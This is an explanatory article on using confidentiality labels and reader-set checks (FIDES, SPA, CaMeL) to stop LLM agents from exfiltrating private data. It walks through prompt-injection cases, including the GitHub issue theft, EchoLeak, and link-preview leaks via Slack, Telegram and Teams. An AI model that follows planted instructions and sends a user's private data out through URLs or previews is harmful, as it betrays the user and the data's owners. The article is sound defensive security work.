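# Tracking confidentiality labels to stop data exfiltration from LLM agents

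## How an agent given private data can leak it

An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM) that runs in a loop and can call tools, which are functions such as reading a mailbox, opening a file or fetching a web page. People give agents access to private mail and documents to work on. Many of these agents can also send messages or load web pages, and an attacker who places text where an agent will read it can sometimes make the agent send private data out. Security researchers call this exfiltration, the transfer of private data to someone not allowed to have it.

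One defence comes from information-flow control, a branch of computer security that dates from the 1970s. Software around the model gives each piece of data a label listing who may read it. When the model writes new text using that data, the software works out a label for the text and blocks any action that would show it to someone not on the list.

### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when an application treats some of that text as requests to act. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the agent's loop as a growing list of messages. A system message holds the developer's standing instructions, and a user message holds the task. An assistant message holds the model's output, which is either a final answer or a request to call a named tool with particular arguments. A tool message holds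 the tool's result.

The application, not the model, runs the tools. It reads each request from the model, decides whether to carry it out, and adds the result to the list. It then turns the whole list into a single string for the model, which produces the next request or the final answer. Because every tool call goes through the application, a developer can put a check there that does not depend on the model's judgement.

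Suppose Dana, an office worker, asks her assistant to summarise a mail from her colleague Omar together with the project budget. The model requests the mail, and the application fetches it and adds it to the model's input. The same then happens with the budget. When the model writes the summary, its input contains the developer's instructions, Dana's request, the full mail and the full budget, one after another.

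### Prompt injection

Putting everything into one string creates a security problem. Developers mark which parts came from the user and which came from tools, and they train models to prioritize the user's instructions, but models do not do this reliably. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content the agent reads, and the model follows them as if they came from the user. If Omar's mail had come from a stranger and contained such instructions, Dana's assistant might have followed them while it had access to her budget.

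The programmer Simon Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) distinguishes it from jailbreaking, in which the user tries to get forbidden output from the model. A jailbreak may embarrass the vendor, but the victim of a prompt injection is usually the user, who has done nothing wrong.

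Programmers can prevent SQL injection by passing the command and the data to the database separately. Language models have no equivalent separation. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has explained that a model does not internally distinguish data from instructions and only predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), according to ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*. The NCSC's guidance, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, calls LLM systems "inherently confusable" and treats prompt injection as a residual risk that no product removes completely.

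Training and filters lower the success rate of attacks, but an attacker can keep rewording the instructions until one version works. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a guard that correctly refuses 99% of unauthorised requests, where an attacker can still exploit the remaining 1%. A rule of thumb in Microsoft's *Information-flow control* is to assume that whatever an agent can do for its user, it can also do through a model's mistake or at an attacker's instruction.

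### Three conditions for theft

A successful injection does not by itself give the attacker any data. Costa and colleagues assume an attacker who can alter some of the content that tools fetch and can observe the effects of some tool calls, but who cannot see the text going into or out of the model. Such an attacker has to get the data out through something observable. Willison names three capabilities that together make theft possible:

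- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image an attacker could have written;
- a way to communicate with the outside world.

Dana's assistant has access to private data because it can open the budget. It is exposed to untrusted content because anyone who knows her address can email her. If it can also send mail, it can communicate outward, so a single mail tool can supply all three.

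An agent can leak data without sending a message, because the address in any web request can contain data. This includes requests to load an image and requests made when the user clicks a link. Any action or output through which data leaves the agent's control is a sink, and an agent usually has more sinks than its developer intended.

In 2025 researchers showed how the three capabilities combine in an agent connected to GitHub, the code-hosting service. An attacker posts an issue (a bug report or request) in a public repository. The agent reads the issue while using the credentials of a user who also has private repositories. It then fetches private content and publishes it where the attacker can read it. Checking permissions one action at a time would not have caught the theft, because the user's credentials allowed both the private read and the public post.

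Willison lists seventeen products and tools in which researchers reported this kind of exfiltration between April 2023 and June 2025. They include ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and Microsoft 365 Copilot, where the flaw is known as EchoLeak. Vendors fixed almost all of the flaws quickly, usually by closing the route through which the data left. That choice makes sense because an assistant that cannot read private files or outside content is of little use. Christodorescu and colleagues reviewed eleven attacks on agentic systems and classed most of them as failures of secure information flow.

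Willison advises people who assemble their own tools to avoid combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to send data out. The advice is sound, but an assistant that reads mail and files and can never send anything leaves much of the work undone. Label tracking is meant to be a narrower restriction, which lets the agent keep all three capabilities but blocks particular data from reaching particular people.

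The narrower restriction also covers leaks that involve no attacker. Microsoft gives the example of an agent told to answer a backlog of mail. One message contains a preview of the quarterly sales figures, and another is from a colleague who asks about them but isn't allowed to see them yet. The agent could leak the figures by answering him, and a filter that looks for planted instructions would miss the leak because the messages contain none.

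### Labels, reader sets and joins

Dana's company already has access control, which determines who may open the budget but not what happens afterwards. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, a 2026 paper, describes access control as a gate that allows or denies an agent the use of a resource, whereas information-flow control tracks where the data goes next.

A confidentiality label records how far a piece of data may spread. The simplest scheme has two labels, public and secret. A more useful one for offices is the reader set, the set of people or systems allowed to read the data. In Dana's case the two documents have these labels:

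- Omar's mail: {Dana, Omar, Li}
- the budget: {Dana, Li, Priya}

The two-label scheme would mark both documents secret, and nobody could tell from that who may see a summary of them.

Data derived from several sources needs a label of its own, and the rule for computing it is the join, written ⊔. For reader sets the join is the intersection. If z comes from x and y, then

R(z) = R(x) ⊔ R(y) = R(x) ∩ R(y),

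where R(x) is the reader set of x. For the summary this gives {Dana, Omar, Li} ∩ {Dana, Li, Priya} = {Dana, Li}. Omar may not read it because it could tell him something about the budget. Priya may not because it could tell her something about the mail. Li had access to both documents and learns nothing new.

Reader sets form a lattice, an ordering in which any two labels have a well-defined join. The bottom label is the set of everyone, which means public data, and the top label is the empty set, which means data nobody may read. Joining labels can remove readers but never add them. The order of joining doesn't matter, so the summary gets the same label whichever document the agent opens first.

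An integrity label records whether data is trusted or may have been written by an attacker. The join of trusted and untrusted data is untrusted. Integrity and confidentiality vary independently. A salary file may be trusted and secret, while a stranger's web page is untrusted and public. Costa and colleagues describe a finer integrity label, the set of possible writers. The join is then the union of these sets, since anyone who could have written to any of the sources could have affected the result.

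The context label is the join of the labels of everything the model has read so far. The table shows this label over the course of Dana's task. In the table, the mail is untrusted, because outsiders can send messages to a mailbox, and the budget is trusted. Costa and colleagues treat the developer's instructions and the user's request as trusted and public by default, though a developer can choose stricter labels.

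| What enters the context | Label of the new item | Context label afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's instructions and Dana's request | everyone; trusted | everyone; trusted |
| Omar's mail | {Dana, Omar, Li}; untrusted | {Dana, Omar, Li}; untrusted |
| The budget | {Dana, Li, Priya}; trusted | {Dana, Li}; untrusted |
| The model's summary | {Dana, Li}; untrusted | {Dana, Li}; untrusted |

These ideas are much older than language models. Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, gave each item in a computer system a security class and defined an operator, also called the join, that gives the class of any result computed from several items. In one of her examples, combined medical and financial information may flow only to places approved for both. She also described earlier systems that gave a running process the join of the classes of everything it had read, which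 is the context label under another name. Myers and Liskov (1997), in *A Decentralized Model for Information Flow Control*, let each data owner specify a separate set of readers, and called the intersection of these sets the effective reader set. If Omar owns the mail and Priya the budget, the summary carries both their policies, and neither owner can cancel the other's. *TaintDroid* (Enck, Gilbert and colleagues, 2010) brought label tracking to Android phones. It labelled data such as location at its source, followed it through apps and files, and logged it when it left the phone. Of the 30 popular apps tested, 15 sent users' locations to advertising servers.

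### Why the output carries every label

In an ordinary program, tracking software can determine which values go into a result. If one line adds a and b and the next copies only a, the copy does not need b's label. A language model instead processes its context as one stream of tokens, so software cannot inspect the process line by line, and the finished text does not reliably show which parts of the context affected it. Dana's summary might say that the team can afford a second contractor, which reveals something about the budget even if the summary quotes no figure from it.

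The safe default is therefore to give the output the join of the labels of all its inputs. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) calls this a conservative over-approximation because it may restrict harmless text but does not omit the label of any source that mattered. With a looser default, rewording a secret would remove its label, making the system easy to bypass. *SPA* (2026), which describes a system for agents that keep data between queries, applies the rule even to an isolated model that has no tools. The model's output inherits the restrictions of its inputs, so passing text through the model cannot make the text less confidential or more trusted.

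The labels block more legitimate sharing as the session gets longer. Suppose Dana next asks the agent for one line from the budget to send to Priya. Priya may read the budget, but the context still contains Omar's mail, so the line gets the label {Dana, Li}, which excludes her. After the agent has spent a day reading documents with different permitted readers, the context label may have shrunk to Dana alone. Researchers call this label creep or label explosion.

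Several groups are trying to work out which inputs actually affected an output. Costa and colleagues describe a method that identifies the messages that influenced an answer, then regenerates the answer from only those messages. The discarded messages can then affect the new answer only through the choice of what to discard. *GIF* (2026) instead estimates how strongly each labelled token influenced a later one, and in one version another language model then decides whether to allow the action. This can let through harmless text that the full join would block, but the final decision again depends on a model's judgement. Costa and colleagues keep the full join in their own system, FIDES, and limit label creep by storing restricted tool results in variables, named stores whose contents the model does not see unless it retrieves them.

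## Checking who may read data before it is sent

Once Dana's summary has a label, software can decide where the summary may go by comparing its reader set with the audience of the sink, meaning everyone who can actually read what arrives there. The audience of an email is its recipients, and the audience of a group chat is its members.

### The reader check

Let S be the reader set of the data and R the audience of the sink, the letters that Costa and colleagues use. The reader check is the rule that the data may go to the sink only if

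R ⊆ S,

so that everyone in the audience is also a permitted reader. Dana's summary has S = {Dana, Li}, which gives these results:

| Where the summary would go | Audience R | Members of R outside S | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail to Li | {Li} | nobody | allowed |
| Mail to Omar | {Omar} | Omar | blocked |
| Mail to Priya | {Priya} | Priya | blocked |
| Mail to Li and Omar together | {Li, Omar} | Omar | blocked |
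| Mail to an outsider | {the outsider} | the outsider | blocked |
| Public web page | everyone | everyone except Dana and Li | blocked |

The check blocks the joint email only because Omar may not read the data, so the agent could still email Li separately. Public data can go to any sink. If the data's reader set is empty, the agent cannot send it to any sink that has a reader.

Microsoft has published policy code that applies the check to a chat tool. Before the agent posts, the code looks up the channel's members and checks whether they are all permitted to read the data. If they are, the post may go ahead. If not, the code shows the user a question that includes the IDs of the members without permission, who would gain access through the post.

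Costa and colleagues write the condition as S ⊑ R, which looks like the opposite inclusion. The symbol ⊑ stands for the lattice's order and means that data with the label on the left may flow to a place with the label on the right. In any lattice, the join fixes the order: a ⊑ b holds exactly when a ⊔ b = b. For reader sets the join is intersection, so S ⊑ R means S ∩ R = R. That equation holds exactly when every member of R is in S, which is R ⊆ S again. The order therefore runs from more readers to fewer:

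everyone ⊑ {Dana, Li, Priya} ⊑ {Dana, Li} ⊑ {Li} ⊑ ∅.

Data may move to the right along this chain, into places with fewer readers, but not to the left.

If a text draws on two sources with reader sets S₁ and S₂, joining their labels gives the reader set S₁ ∩ S₂, and R ⊆ S₁ ∩ S₂ holds exactly when R ⊆ S₁ and R ⊆ S₂ both hold. A single test on the summary's label therefore gives the same answer as separate tests on the mail and the budget. The software can keep one label for a context built from hundreds of documents and still check that every recipient may read all of them.

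### How labels reach a tool call

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built, divides the agent's software into a planner and a planning loop. The planner keeps the conversation history and chooses the next action, which is to query the model, call a tool or finish with an answer. The planning loop carries that action out. In the simplest version, labels move between them as follows:

1. A message reaches the planner with a label. The planner adds the message to the history and joins its label to the context label.
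2. If the message came from the user or from a tool, the planner has the loop query the model with the whole history. The loop gives the model's reply the context label.
3. If the reply requests a tool call, the planner labels the choice of tool and each argument. They all get the label of the reply.
4. The loop tests the labelled call against the policy for that tool, which may include the reader check. If the call fails, the loop stops and the tool does not run.
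5. If the call passes, the loop runs the tool. It labels the result with the join of the call's label, the arguments' labels and the labels of any stored data the tool may have read. It gives the same label to any stored data the tool may have changed.
6. The result goes to the planner as a new message, and the cycle starts again.

Suppose Dana asks the agent to mail the summary to Li. Her request is public and trusted, and so is the call that fetches Omar's mail. The result gets the mail's own label, {Dana, Omar, Li} and untrusted. The model has read the mail by the time it asks for the budget, so that second call is no longer labeled public or trusted. By step 5, the fetched copy of the budget gets the label {Dana, Li} and untrusted, although the file is trusted and Priya may read it. The copy's label is stricter than the file's because a model that has read the mail could put words from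 it into a search, and the search results would then reveal something about the mail.

When the model requests the outgoing mail, the choice of tool, the recipient's address and the text are all labeled {Dana, Li} and untrusted. The reader check allows the mail if the address is Li's. If the address is Omar's, the loop stops at step 4. It does not consult the model, so it stops whether the model chose Omar for a good reason or because of an attacker.

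Labelling the data that a tool changes, as in step 5, prevents the agent from bypassing the restrictions on the summary by saving it to a notes file and opening the file again.

FIDES applies step 4 only to tool calls. Costa and colleagues treat the agent's answers to its user as harmless, and suggest checking every action the planner returns where that assumption fails, as it does if the program displaying the answer automatically fetches an image named in it. In their formal description, the loop aborts when a call fails the check, but in their tests it sent the model a notice in place of the tool's result so that the agent could look for another way to finish the task.

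### Keeping an argument's own label

In the simple version of the loop, everything the model reads restricts everything it writes afterwards. The full version of FIDES reduces this problem by showing the model less data. When a tool result arrives, the planner compares the label of each part with the context label. If reading a part would make the context label stricter, the planner stores that part in a variable with its label and gives the model only the variable's name, so the context label doesn't change.

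The model can still use the hidden content by writing the variable's name as an argument in a tool call. Just before the check, the planner replaces the name with the stored content and its label. The choice of tool and each argument can therefore have separate labels.

This lets Dana send Priya one line from the budget even after the agent has read Omar's mail. FIDES stores the mail and the budget in separate variables, so the context stays public and trusted. To find the line, the agent queries a separate model that has no tools and receives only the question and the variables the agent names. FIDES puts the answer in a new variable, whose label is the join of the context label and the labels of the variables used. The query used only the budget, so the line has the label {Dana, Li, Priya} and may go to Priya. A summary of both documents, made in the same way, would still have the label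 {Dana, Li}.

Microsoft gives an example of a call with mixed labels in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. An agent is about to post a message in a chat channel. The call as a whole is labeled untrusted and public, but the message text is labeled trusted and only two people may read it. A check that used only the label of the whole call would treat the text as public and let the agent post it in any channel.

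Variables help less when the agent must read the content to decide what to do next. If Dana tells her agent to complete today's tasks on her to-do list, the model cannot plan from a variable's name. FIDES has a tool that reveals a variable's content to the model, and the content's label then joins the context label. Kolluri and colleagues describe CaMeL, another system that hides tool results in variables, as stricter on this point, because its plan cannot depend on results that arrive while the agent works.

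In their tests, Costa and colleagues hid only untrusted data from the model, so confidential data from trusted sources still entered the context. Dana's budget would have entered but Omar's mail would not, leaving the context label as {Dana, Li, Priya}. Two trusted files with different readers would both have entered, and the label would have shrunk as before. The tested version therefore prevented only part of the label creep that the full algorithm can avoid.

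An argument's label covers its contents, but an outsider may also learn something from the fact that the agent sent the argument. FIDES enforces explicit secrecy, which does not cover this kind of leak, called an implicit flow.

### When an injection succeeds

The reader check gives the same result whether Dana asked for an email or a stranger's planted instructions caused it. FIDES therefore has a separate trusted-action rule, which allows a tool call only if no untrusted data influenced the decision to make it. To apply this rule, the loop checks the integrity label on the choice of tool.

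Kolluri and colleagues express both rules as limits on labels. Each tool has a maximum label for the call and for each argument, and a call passes if its labels are at or below these limits. The trusted-action rule limits the call to (trusted, ∅). The empty set is the top of the confidentiality order, so any reader set satisfies this limit and only integrity matters. The reader check limits the outgoing data to (untrusted, R). Since untrusted is the top of the integrity order, any integrity label passes and the result depends only on the readers.

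The rules check different things, so a call can pass either one and fail the other. The table shows all four combinations for Dana's summary, with the outcome under two policies: one accepts calls that pass either rule, and the other accepts only calls that pass both.

| Trusted-action rule | Reader check | Example | Either is enough | Both required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| passes | passes | Dana asks the agent to send the summary to Li | allowed | allowed |
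| passes | fails | Dana asks the agent to send it to Omar | allowed | blocked |
| fails | passes | Planted instructions make the agent send it to Li | allowed | blocked |
| fails | fails | Planted instructions make the agent send it to the attacker | blocked | blocked |

The two examples in which Dana decides assume the agent keeps Omar's mail in a variable. If the model had read the mail directly, its next decision would count as untrusted even if the model did exactly what Dana asked.

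When Dana asks the agent to send Omar the summary, no attacker is involved, but Omar would learn something about the budget. Dana may intend that, or she may have forgotten that he has no access to the budget. Costa and colleagues assume she intends it, an approach called robust declassification. The assumption is reasonable if Dana knows which sources the summary uses, but weaker if the agent chose them.

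When planted instructions make the agent write to Li, no data reaches anyone who lacks access to it. But Li still receives an email from Dana's address that an attacker partly wrote, and it might include a request to pay a false invoice. The reader check limits what a successful injection can send, and to whom, but does not prevent the injection itself. If the attacker wants the agent to delete files or move money, there may be no private data for the check to examine. In the tests of FIDES, for instance, planted instructions could still make the agent add an event to the user's calendar, because an event without participants discloses nothing to anyone.

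The trusted-action rule blocks these actions, but it also blocks many that the user wants. Once the model has read one message from outside, the rule stops every later call it covers, including a mail to Li that Dana asked for. If all mail had to satisfy both rules, an assistant would be of little use for answering mail. If mail has to satisfy only one of them, the only case blocked is the last row of the table, where private data goes to an attacker.

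Costa and colleagues require calls to satisfy only one of the two rules for tools that send mail and chat messages, create calendar events or add text to a file. They use the trusted-action rule alone for bank transfers, bookings, deletions and password changes. Only the tool that adds participants to an existing calendar event has to satisfy both rules. Microsoft's chat policy also accepts either rule, and if both fail, it prompts the user instead of blocking the post.

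*SPA*, the system for agents that keep data between queries, is stricter. Each tool has a confidentiality limit and a minimum integrity level, and SPA checks the whole plan against both before it runs any tool. A developer can still set a tool's minimum integrity low enough to accept untrusted data.

The formal trusted-action rule in FIDES requires both the decision to call a tool and the call's arguments to be trusted, but the version that Costa and colleagues tested checks only the decision. Suppose Dana asks her agent to send the summary to the address given in Omar's mail. The agent can pass the address in a variable without showing it to the model. The decision to send counts as trusted because Dana made it, but whoever wrote the mail chose the recipient. If a trusted decision is enough on its own, the summary goes to that address even when the reader check fails.

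The attacker can do this with just a false address, without planting any instructions. In a similar example from *SPA*, a user asks an agent to pay an invoice that contains the attacker's account number. Costa and colleagues describe a sensible compromise for messages, in which the decision to send and the recipient must be trusted but the message body may contain untrusted text.

### Permissions and text scanners

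Access control would not stop Dana's agent from sending Omar the summary, because the agent is allowed both to open the budget and to email him. As in the GitHub theft, the leak happens only when the two actions are combined. The reader check can catch it because the summary still carries the budget's label when the agent tries to send it.

Many companies also scan outgoing messages for text that looks confidential, such as card numbers or passwords. A scanner would find no figure in a summary telling Omar that the team can afford a second contractor, and it may not recognise budget figures that an attacker has had the model encode. The reader check ignores the wording and uses only the label. It blocks both messages because they come from a context that contains the budget.

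The reader check blocks some harmless messages because it depends on what data the model has read, not on what the message says. If the model has read a budget that Omar may not see, a reply to him that only confirms a meeting time fails the check. A scanner that looks for sensitive content would let that reply through. It could also catch a password in a file mislabelled as public, which the reader check would miss. A company has good reason to use both, though only the reader check gives a result that does not depend on how the attacker words the data.

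### Where reader sets come from

So far Dana's documents have had correct labels. In a real system, software has to label data each time a tool returns it. Costa and colleagues wrote functions that wrap the tools and label their results. For an email, the functions list the sender and recipients as the readers. Microsoft's example of the early sales figures uses the same method. Priya's email with the figures has the reader set {Alex, Priya}, and Marco's question has {Alex, Marco}. A reply based on both has {Alex}, the only reader they share, so the agent may not send it to Marco on its own. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the reply would have {Alex, Marco} and the agent could send it.

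The natural source for a file's confidentiality label is the list of people with permission to open it. For code, Microsoft and GitHub use the repository's visibility. GitHub's MCP server can label content from public repositories as public and untrusted, and content from private repositories as private and trusted. When a tool's maker provides no labels, Microsoft suggests cautiously treating the tool's results as private if it requires the user to log in.

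A label that lists too few readers blocks legitimate sharing but doesn't leak anything. Costa and colleagues note that more people may have seen an email than its headers show. If Omar forwarded his email to Priya, for example, she has already read it, but the label still excludes her, so the agent refuses to send her a summary of it.

A reader set that is too large can defeat the check. Suppose the tool that opens the budget returns no label, and the software treats unlabelled data as public. The summary's reader set is then

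{Dana, Omar, Li} ∩ everyone = {Dana, Omar, Li},

and the agent may send the summary to Omar. Nothing in the calculation shows that a label was missing, because intersecting with "everyone" changes nothing. A default of {Dana} would have stopped the mail.

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced a version of FIDES for Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. According to the toolkit's documentation, tool output without a label counts as untrusted and public unless the developer changes the setting. The documentation presents this default as safe, but it is safe only for integrity, which concerns who wrote the data. Confidential data is treated as public if it has no label. In the documentation's main example, an agent reads a file of secret keys, and a limit on its comment tool stops it from posting them in public because the developer labelled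 the file's content private. Without that label, the keys would count as public and the limit would not stop the agent from posting them.

Labels can also be too coarse. Agent Framework uses three levels: public, private and a stricter one for personal data such as credentials. Both of Dana's documents would be private. If the developer also set the limit to private for a chat channel that the whole company reads, the agent could post the budget there. GitHub's labels have a similar problem. Microsoft explains that an agent working only on private repositories can finish its task without interruption. But two private repositories may have different members, and a label that records only "private" doesn't distinguish between them. The agent could therefore move text from one to the other and show it to people who have no access to the original.

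Reader sets taken from file permissions repeat any mistakes in those permissions. If someone has accidentally shared the budget with the whole company, the agent is allowed to send it to anyone there. Permissions can also change after a label is saved. *SPA* stores a label with each saved result and restores it when a later query uses the result. If Li lost access to the budget in the meantime, the restored label would still list her unless the software checked the file's permissions again.

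Attackers have some influence over labels too, since anyone who writes to Dana chooses who receives that mail. Copying in more people does not help an attacker read the budget, because a join never adds readers. But an attacker can easily remove readers from the context label. A stranger's mail to Dana alone has the reader set {Dana, the stranger}. If the model reads it along with the budget, the context label becomes {Dana}, and the agent can no longer send Li anything it writes from that context. An ordinary advertisement has the same effect. Keeping such mail in a variable avoids the problem until the model needs to read it.

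## Finding out who can read what an agent sends

To test R ⊆ S, the software needs a correct label on Dana's summary and must also work out R, the audience of the sink. The check may block a harmless message if the software's estimate of R includes people who can't read it. If the estimate leaves out someone who can, the check may pass and let the data leak, even when the label is accurate.

### Recipients and audience

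The recipients are the people or channels that the agent names in a tool call. The audience is often the same people, but common features of networks and chat services can make it larger.

A call that fetches a web page names no recipient, but the operator of the page's server receives the full URL the agent requested. Websites commonly log these URLs, as OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains, so the operator can read any private data in them. The server may also redirect the request to a second server, whose operator then becomes a recipient too.

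Readers added by a relay are harder to notice. The agent sends data to a permitted service, which forwards it to an outside server. A Microsoft Teams preview service did this in the EchoLeak attack, according to trackr.live's *The Model Writes the URL That Leaks Your Data*.

Chat channels can also have readers the sender doesn't expect. A channel that Dana thinks of as her team's may include a contractor with a guest account, and someone who joins next month can often read today's messages. Any action that admits a new reader therefore discloses what is already there. *Trust No AI* (Rehberger, 2024) describes a ChatGPT plugin that let a malicious web page change a user's GitHub repositories from private to public, so the attacker did not need the agent to send a file. OpenAI removed the plugin.

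A new member of a channel should be allowed to read every message already in it, so if those messages have reader sets S₁, …, Sₙ, the member should belong to S₁ ∩ … ∩ Sₙ. In the FIDES tests, the reader check applied when the agent added participants to a calendar event, but not when it added someone to a Slack channel or shared a file. In one worked example, the agent adds a user, Alice, to a channel whose name comes from untrusted data, and no rule checks whether Alice may read the messages there.

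### Why a domain name is a poor substitute

Many companies keep a list of internet domains that their software may contact, but that list can't be used directly as the audience. A reader set contains people and accounts, so to compare it with a domain, which identifies a group of servers, the software would need a list of everyone who can receive data through that domain.

The list of possible readers may be short for a server that only Dana's colleagues use, but for a public storage service it includes every customer, and the attacker can become one. An agent could upload the budget to the attacker's account on a domain that the company uses every day. The GitHub theft of 2025 also stayed within one service, so a filter that compared domains would not have blocked it.

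OpenAI points out that a link can also start at a trusted domain and immediately redirect elsewhere, so a check on the first domain can miss the final destination. Strict lists interrupt people who visit ordinary but unlisted sites, and frequent warnings train them to click through without thinking. A domain list still reduces the number of servers an attacker can use, but it can't serve as R.

### Fixed and computed audiences

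A developer can give a tool one fixed audience or write code that computes the audience from the arguments of each call. Let R(a) be the audience when the tool runs with arguments a. A fixed audience F is safe only if it includes everyone whom any permitted call could reach:

F ⊇ ⋃ₐ R(a).

For a tool that posts to a public forum, F is everyone, and using a fixed audience loses no precision. For a tool limited to one chat channel, F is the channel's members. A general mail tool can reach any address, so its fixed audience also has to be everyone. The agent could then mail only public data, so it could never send Dana's summary to Li.

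Computing the audience avoids this restriction. When the agent addresses a message to Li, the code returns {Li}. When the agent addresses a mailing list or a channel, the code has to look up the members when the call is made, because an older list may be missing someone. This takes more work than using a fixed audience, and it makes the result depend on an argument that an attacker may have chosen.

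That dependence is harmless as long as permission comes from somewhere else. If planted instructions make the agent address the summary to the attacker, the summary's reader set is still {Dana, Li}, so it doesn't pass the check.

The check fails when the software treats the attacker's choice of recipient as evidence that the recipient is authorised. Costa and colleagues infer an email's readers from its sender and recipients, which is reasonable for mail that a person has already sent. Suppose a developer applies the same method to drafts, and planted instructions make the agent save a draft that contains the budget and is addressed to the attacker. When the agent opens the draft, the software reads the address line and assigns the reader set {Dana, attacker}. The reader check then allows the agent to send the text to the attacker. The label that FIDES gives to saved data prevents this, but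 only if it takes precedence over the address line.

The same failure can occur on the other side of the comparison if the software identifies people by display name. An attacker can open an account with the display name "Li", and the software will compute R = {Li} even though the message goes to the attacker. A safer design looks up each recipient's account identifier in a directory that outsiders can't edit. It uses only the data's label, not the call, to decide who may read the data.

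### A permitted message that contacts another server

If a message contains a link, even a correct list of accounts may not include everyone who can read what the agent sends. Many chat services "unfurl" links, which means they generate a preview with the linked page's title, description or image. To do this, software has to request the page, usually before anyone clicks the link.

Suppose Dana's agent has read Omar's mail, the budget and a public web page. The page's reader set is everyone, so the context label remains {Dana, Li}, but the page contains planted instructions. The leak then takes four steps:

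1. The model writes a message to Li that includes a link to the attacker's server. The budget total forms part of the URL.
2. The software computes R = {Li}. Since {Li} ⊆ {Dana, Li}, the reader check passes and the agent sends the message.
3. The chat service finds the link and requests the URL to build a preview.
4. The attacker reads the budget total in the server's log.

Li does not have to click the link or even open the message. The agent's computer has contacted only the chat service, so a firewall on that computer would record no connection to the attacker.

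The mistake is in step 2. Let T be the set of people who can read the message in the chat, and U the set of URLs in the message that some software will fetch automatically. For each URL u, let O(u) be the operators of all servers that receive the request, including any reached by redirect. The audience is then

R = T ∪ ⋃ O(u), with u ranging over U.

In the example, T = {Li} and O(u) = {attacker}. The corrected audience is {Li, attacker}, which is not a subset of {Dana, Li}, so the check blocks the message. Strictly speaking, the chat service's operator is also part of the audience. A company that already keeps confidential conversations on the service has accepted the operator as a reader, and can add the operator to the reader sets of the data it allows there.

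### Leaks through previews and opened messages

Slack, the workplace chat service, generates previews by default for links posted by people or software. *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*, a 2024 post on Rehberger's security blog Embrace The Red, demonstrates this with a link posted through a Slack app and a record of the request Slack then made to the linked server. Rehberger's *Trust No AI* lists Discord and Microsoft Teams as other services that fetch links this way.

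In 2025 Rehberger found the flaw in Anthropic's Slack MCP server, a widely used program that lets an agent read and post Slack messages. Anthropic had published the server as one of its reference examples, and it did not turn previews off. Embrace The Red's *Security Advisory* describes a demonstration in which an agent read the latest message in one channel and put its text into a link, which it posted in a private channel. Slack's preview request delivered the text to an outside web server. In another demonstration, a coding agent leaked a secret key from a developer's settings file. When the link was to an image, three separate Slack programs made requests, so the data was sent out several times.

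Fixing the audience failed as a safeguard. An administrator could restrict the server to a single private channel and might then have let the agent post there without approval, assuming that only the channel's members would see the result. The restriction kept every message inside that channel but didn't limit which servers Slack contacted because of those messages.

Rehberger reported the flaw to Anthropic on 27 May 2025, and Anthropic archived the program two days later, though he did not know whether the two were connected. Anthropic did not plan to fix the flaw, although the program was still getting more than 14,000 downloads a week. The download count does not measure how many installations an attacker could exploit, because the agent must also have private data and read untrusted content. VulnCheck's *Anthropic Slack MCP Server Data Exfiltration via Link Unfurling* rated the flaw 9.3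 out of 10, compared with Rehberger's 7.5, and classed all default installations as affected.

An agent can leak data through a link preview even if it has no tool for posting messages. When people use an agent through a messaging app, its ordinary answers are chat messages. In 2026, PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* showed that OpenClaw, a popular agent, was exposed in this way when used through Telegram with the default settings. FIDES, in its usual form, would miss this leak because it does not check answers to the user. The user is the only person in the conversation, but the audience also includes the operator of any server that Telegram contacts for a preview.

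PromptArmor, a security firm, also ran a public website that recorded preview requests and let visitors report which agent and app had produced them. TechNadu's *AI Agents Leak Data via Messaging App Link Previews* lists Slack, Discord and Microsoft Teams with Copilot Studio among the platforms at risk. Visitors to PromptArmor's website chose which combinations of agent and app to test, so its results can show that a combination leaks but not what share of agents leak.

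PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes another attack from 2026, on a Microsoft agent that works with a user's files. A malicious file of added instructions made the agent send its user a Teams message containing images from the attacker's site. The image URLs contained download links to the user's files. When the user opened the message, the images loaded and the attacker received the links, which worked without a further login. Willison (2026) explains in a note of the same title that the agent could send messages to its user's own inbox without approval.

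A message can leak data even when the user is its only recipient, so the set U has to include URLs that the chat service fetches on delivery and those that the recipient's software fetches when the message is opened. The download links also needed their own labels. Anyone who has such a link can open the file, so the link should have the same reader set as the file.

### Turning previews off, removing URLs, and checking them

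The simplest remedy is to turn previews off. Slack accepts two settings with each message, one for ordinary links and one for media such as images. Rehberger added both to the functions in Anthropic's program that post messages and replies, and the preview requests stopped. OpenClaw has a similar setting for Telegram. The developer should hard-code these settings in the tool. If they were arguments of the call, a model under an attacker's influence could turn previews back on.

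Turning previews off stops the chat service from sending the URL to the attacker, but Li still has a link that contains the budget total. If she clicks it, her browser makes the same request. The fix also works only if the messaging app offers the setting. PromptArmor has asked app makers to allow separate preview settings for each chat or channel, so that previews can be turned off in an agent's channel and stay on elsewhere.

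Removing URLs from messages, or refusing to send messages that contain them, prevents both the preview and the click. But then the agent can't send Li a link to a document she needs. The filter must also detect everything the chat service will turn into a link, including an address typed without the usual prefix.

The tests of FIDES used a narrower version of this remedy. The reader check failed if a message contained an untrusted link, even when every recipient could read the text. If untrusted data had influenced the decision to post in Slack, the agent could still post information that all the channel's members were allowed to see, as long as the message contained no URLs.

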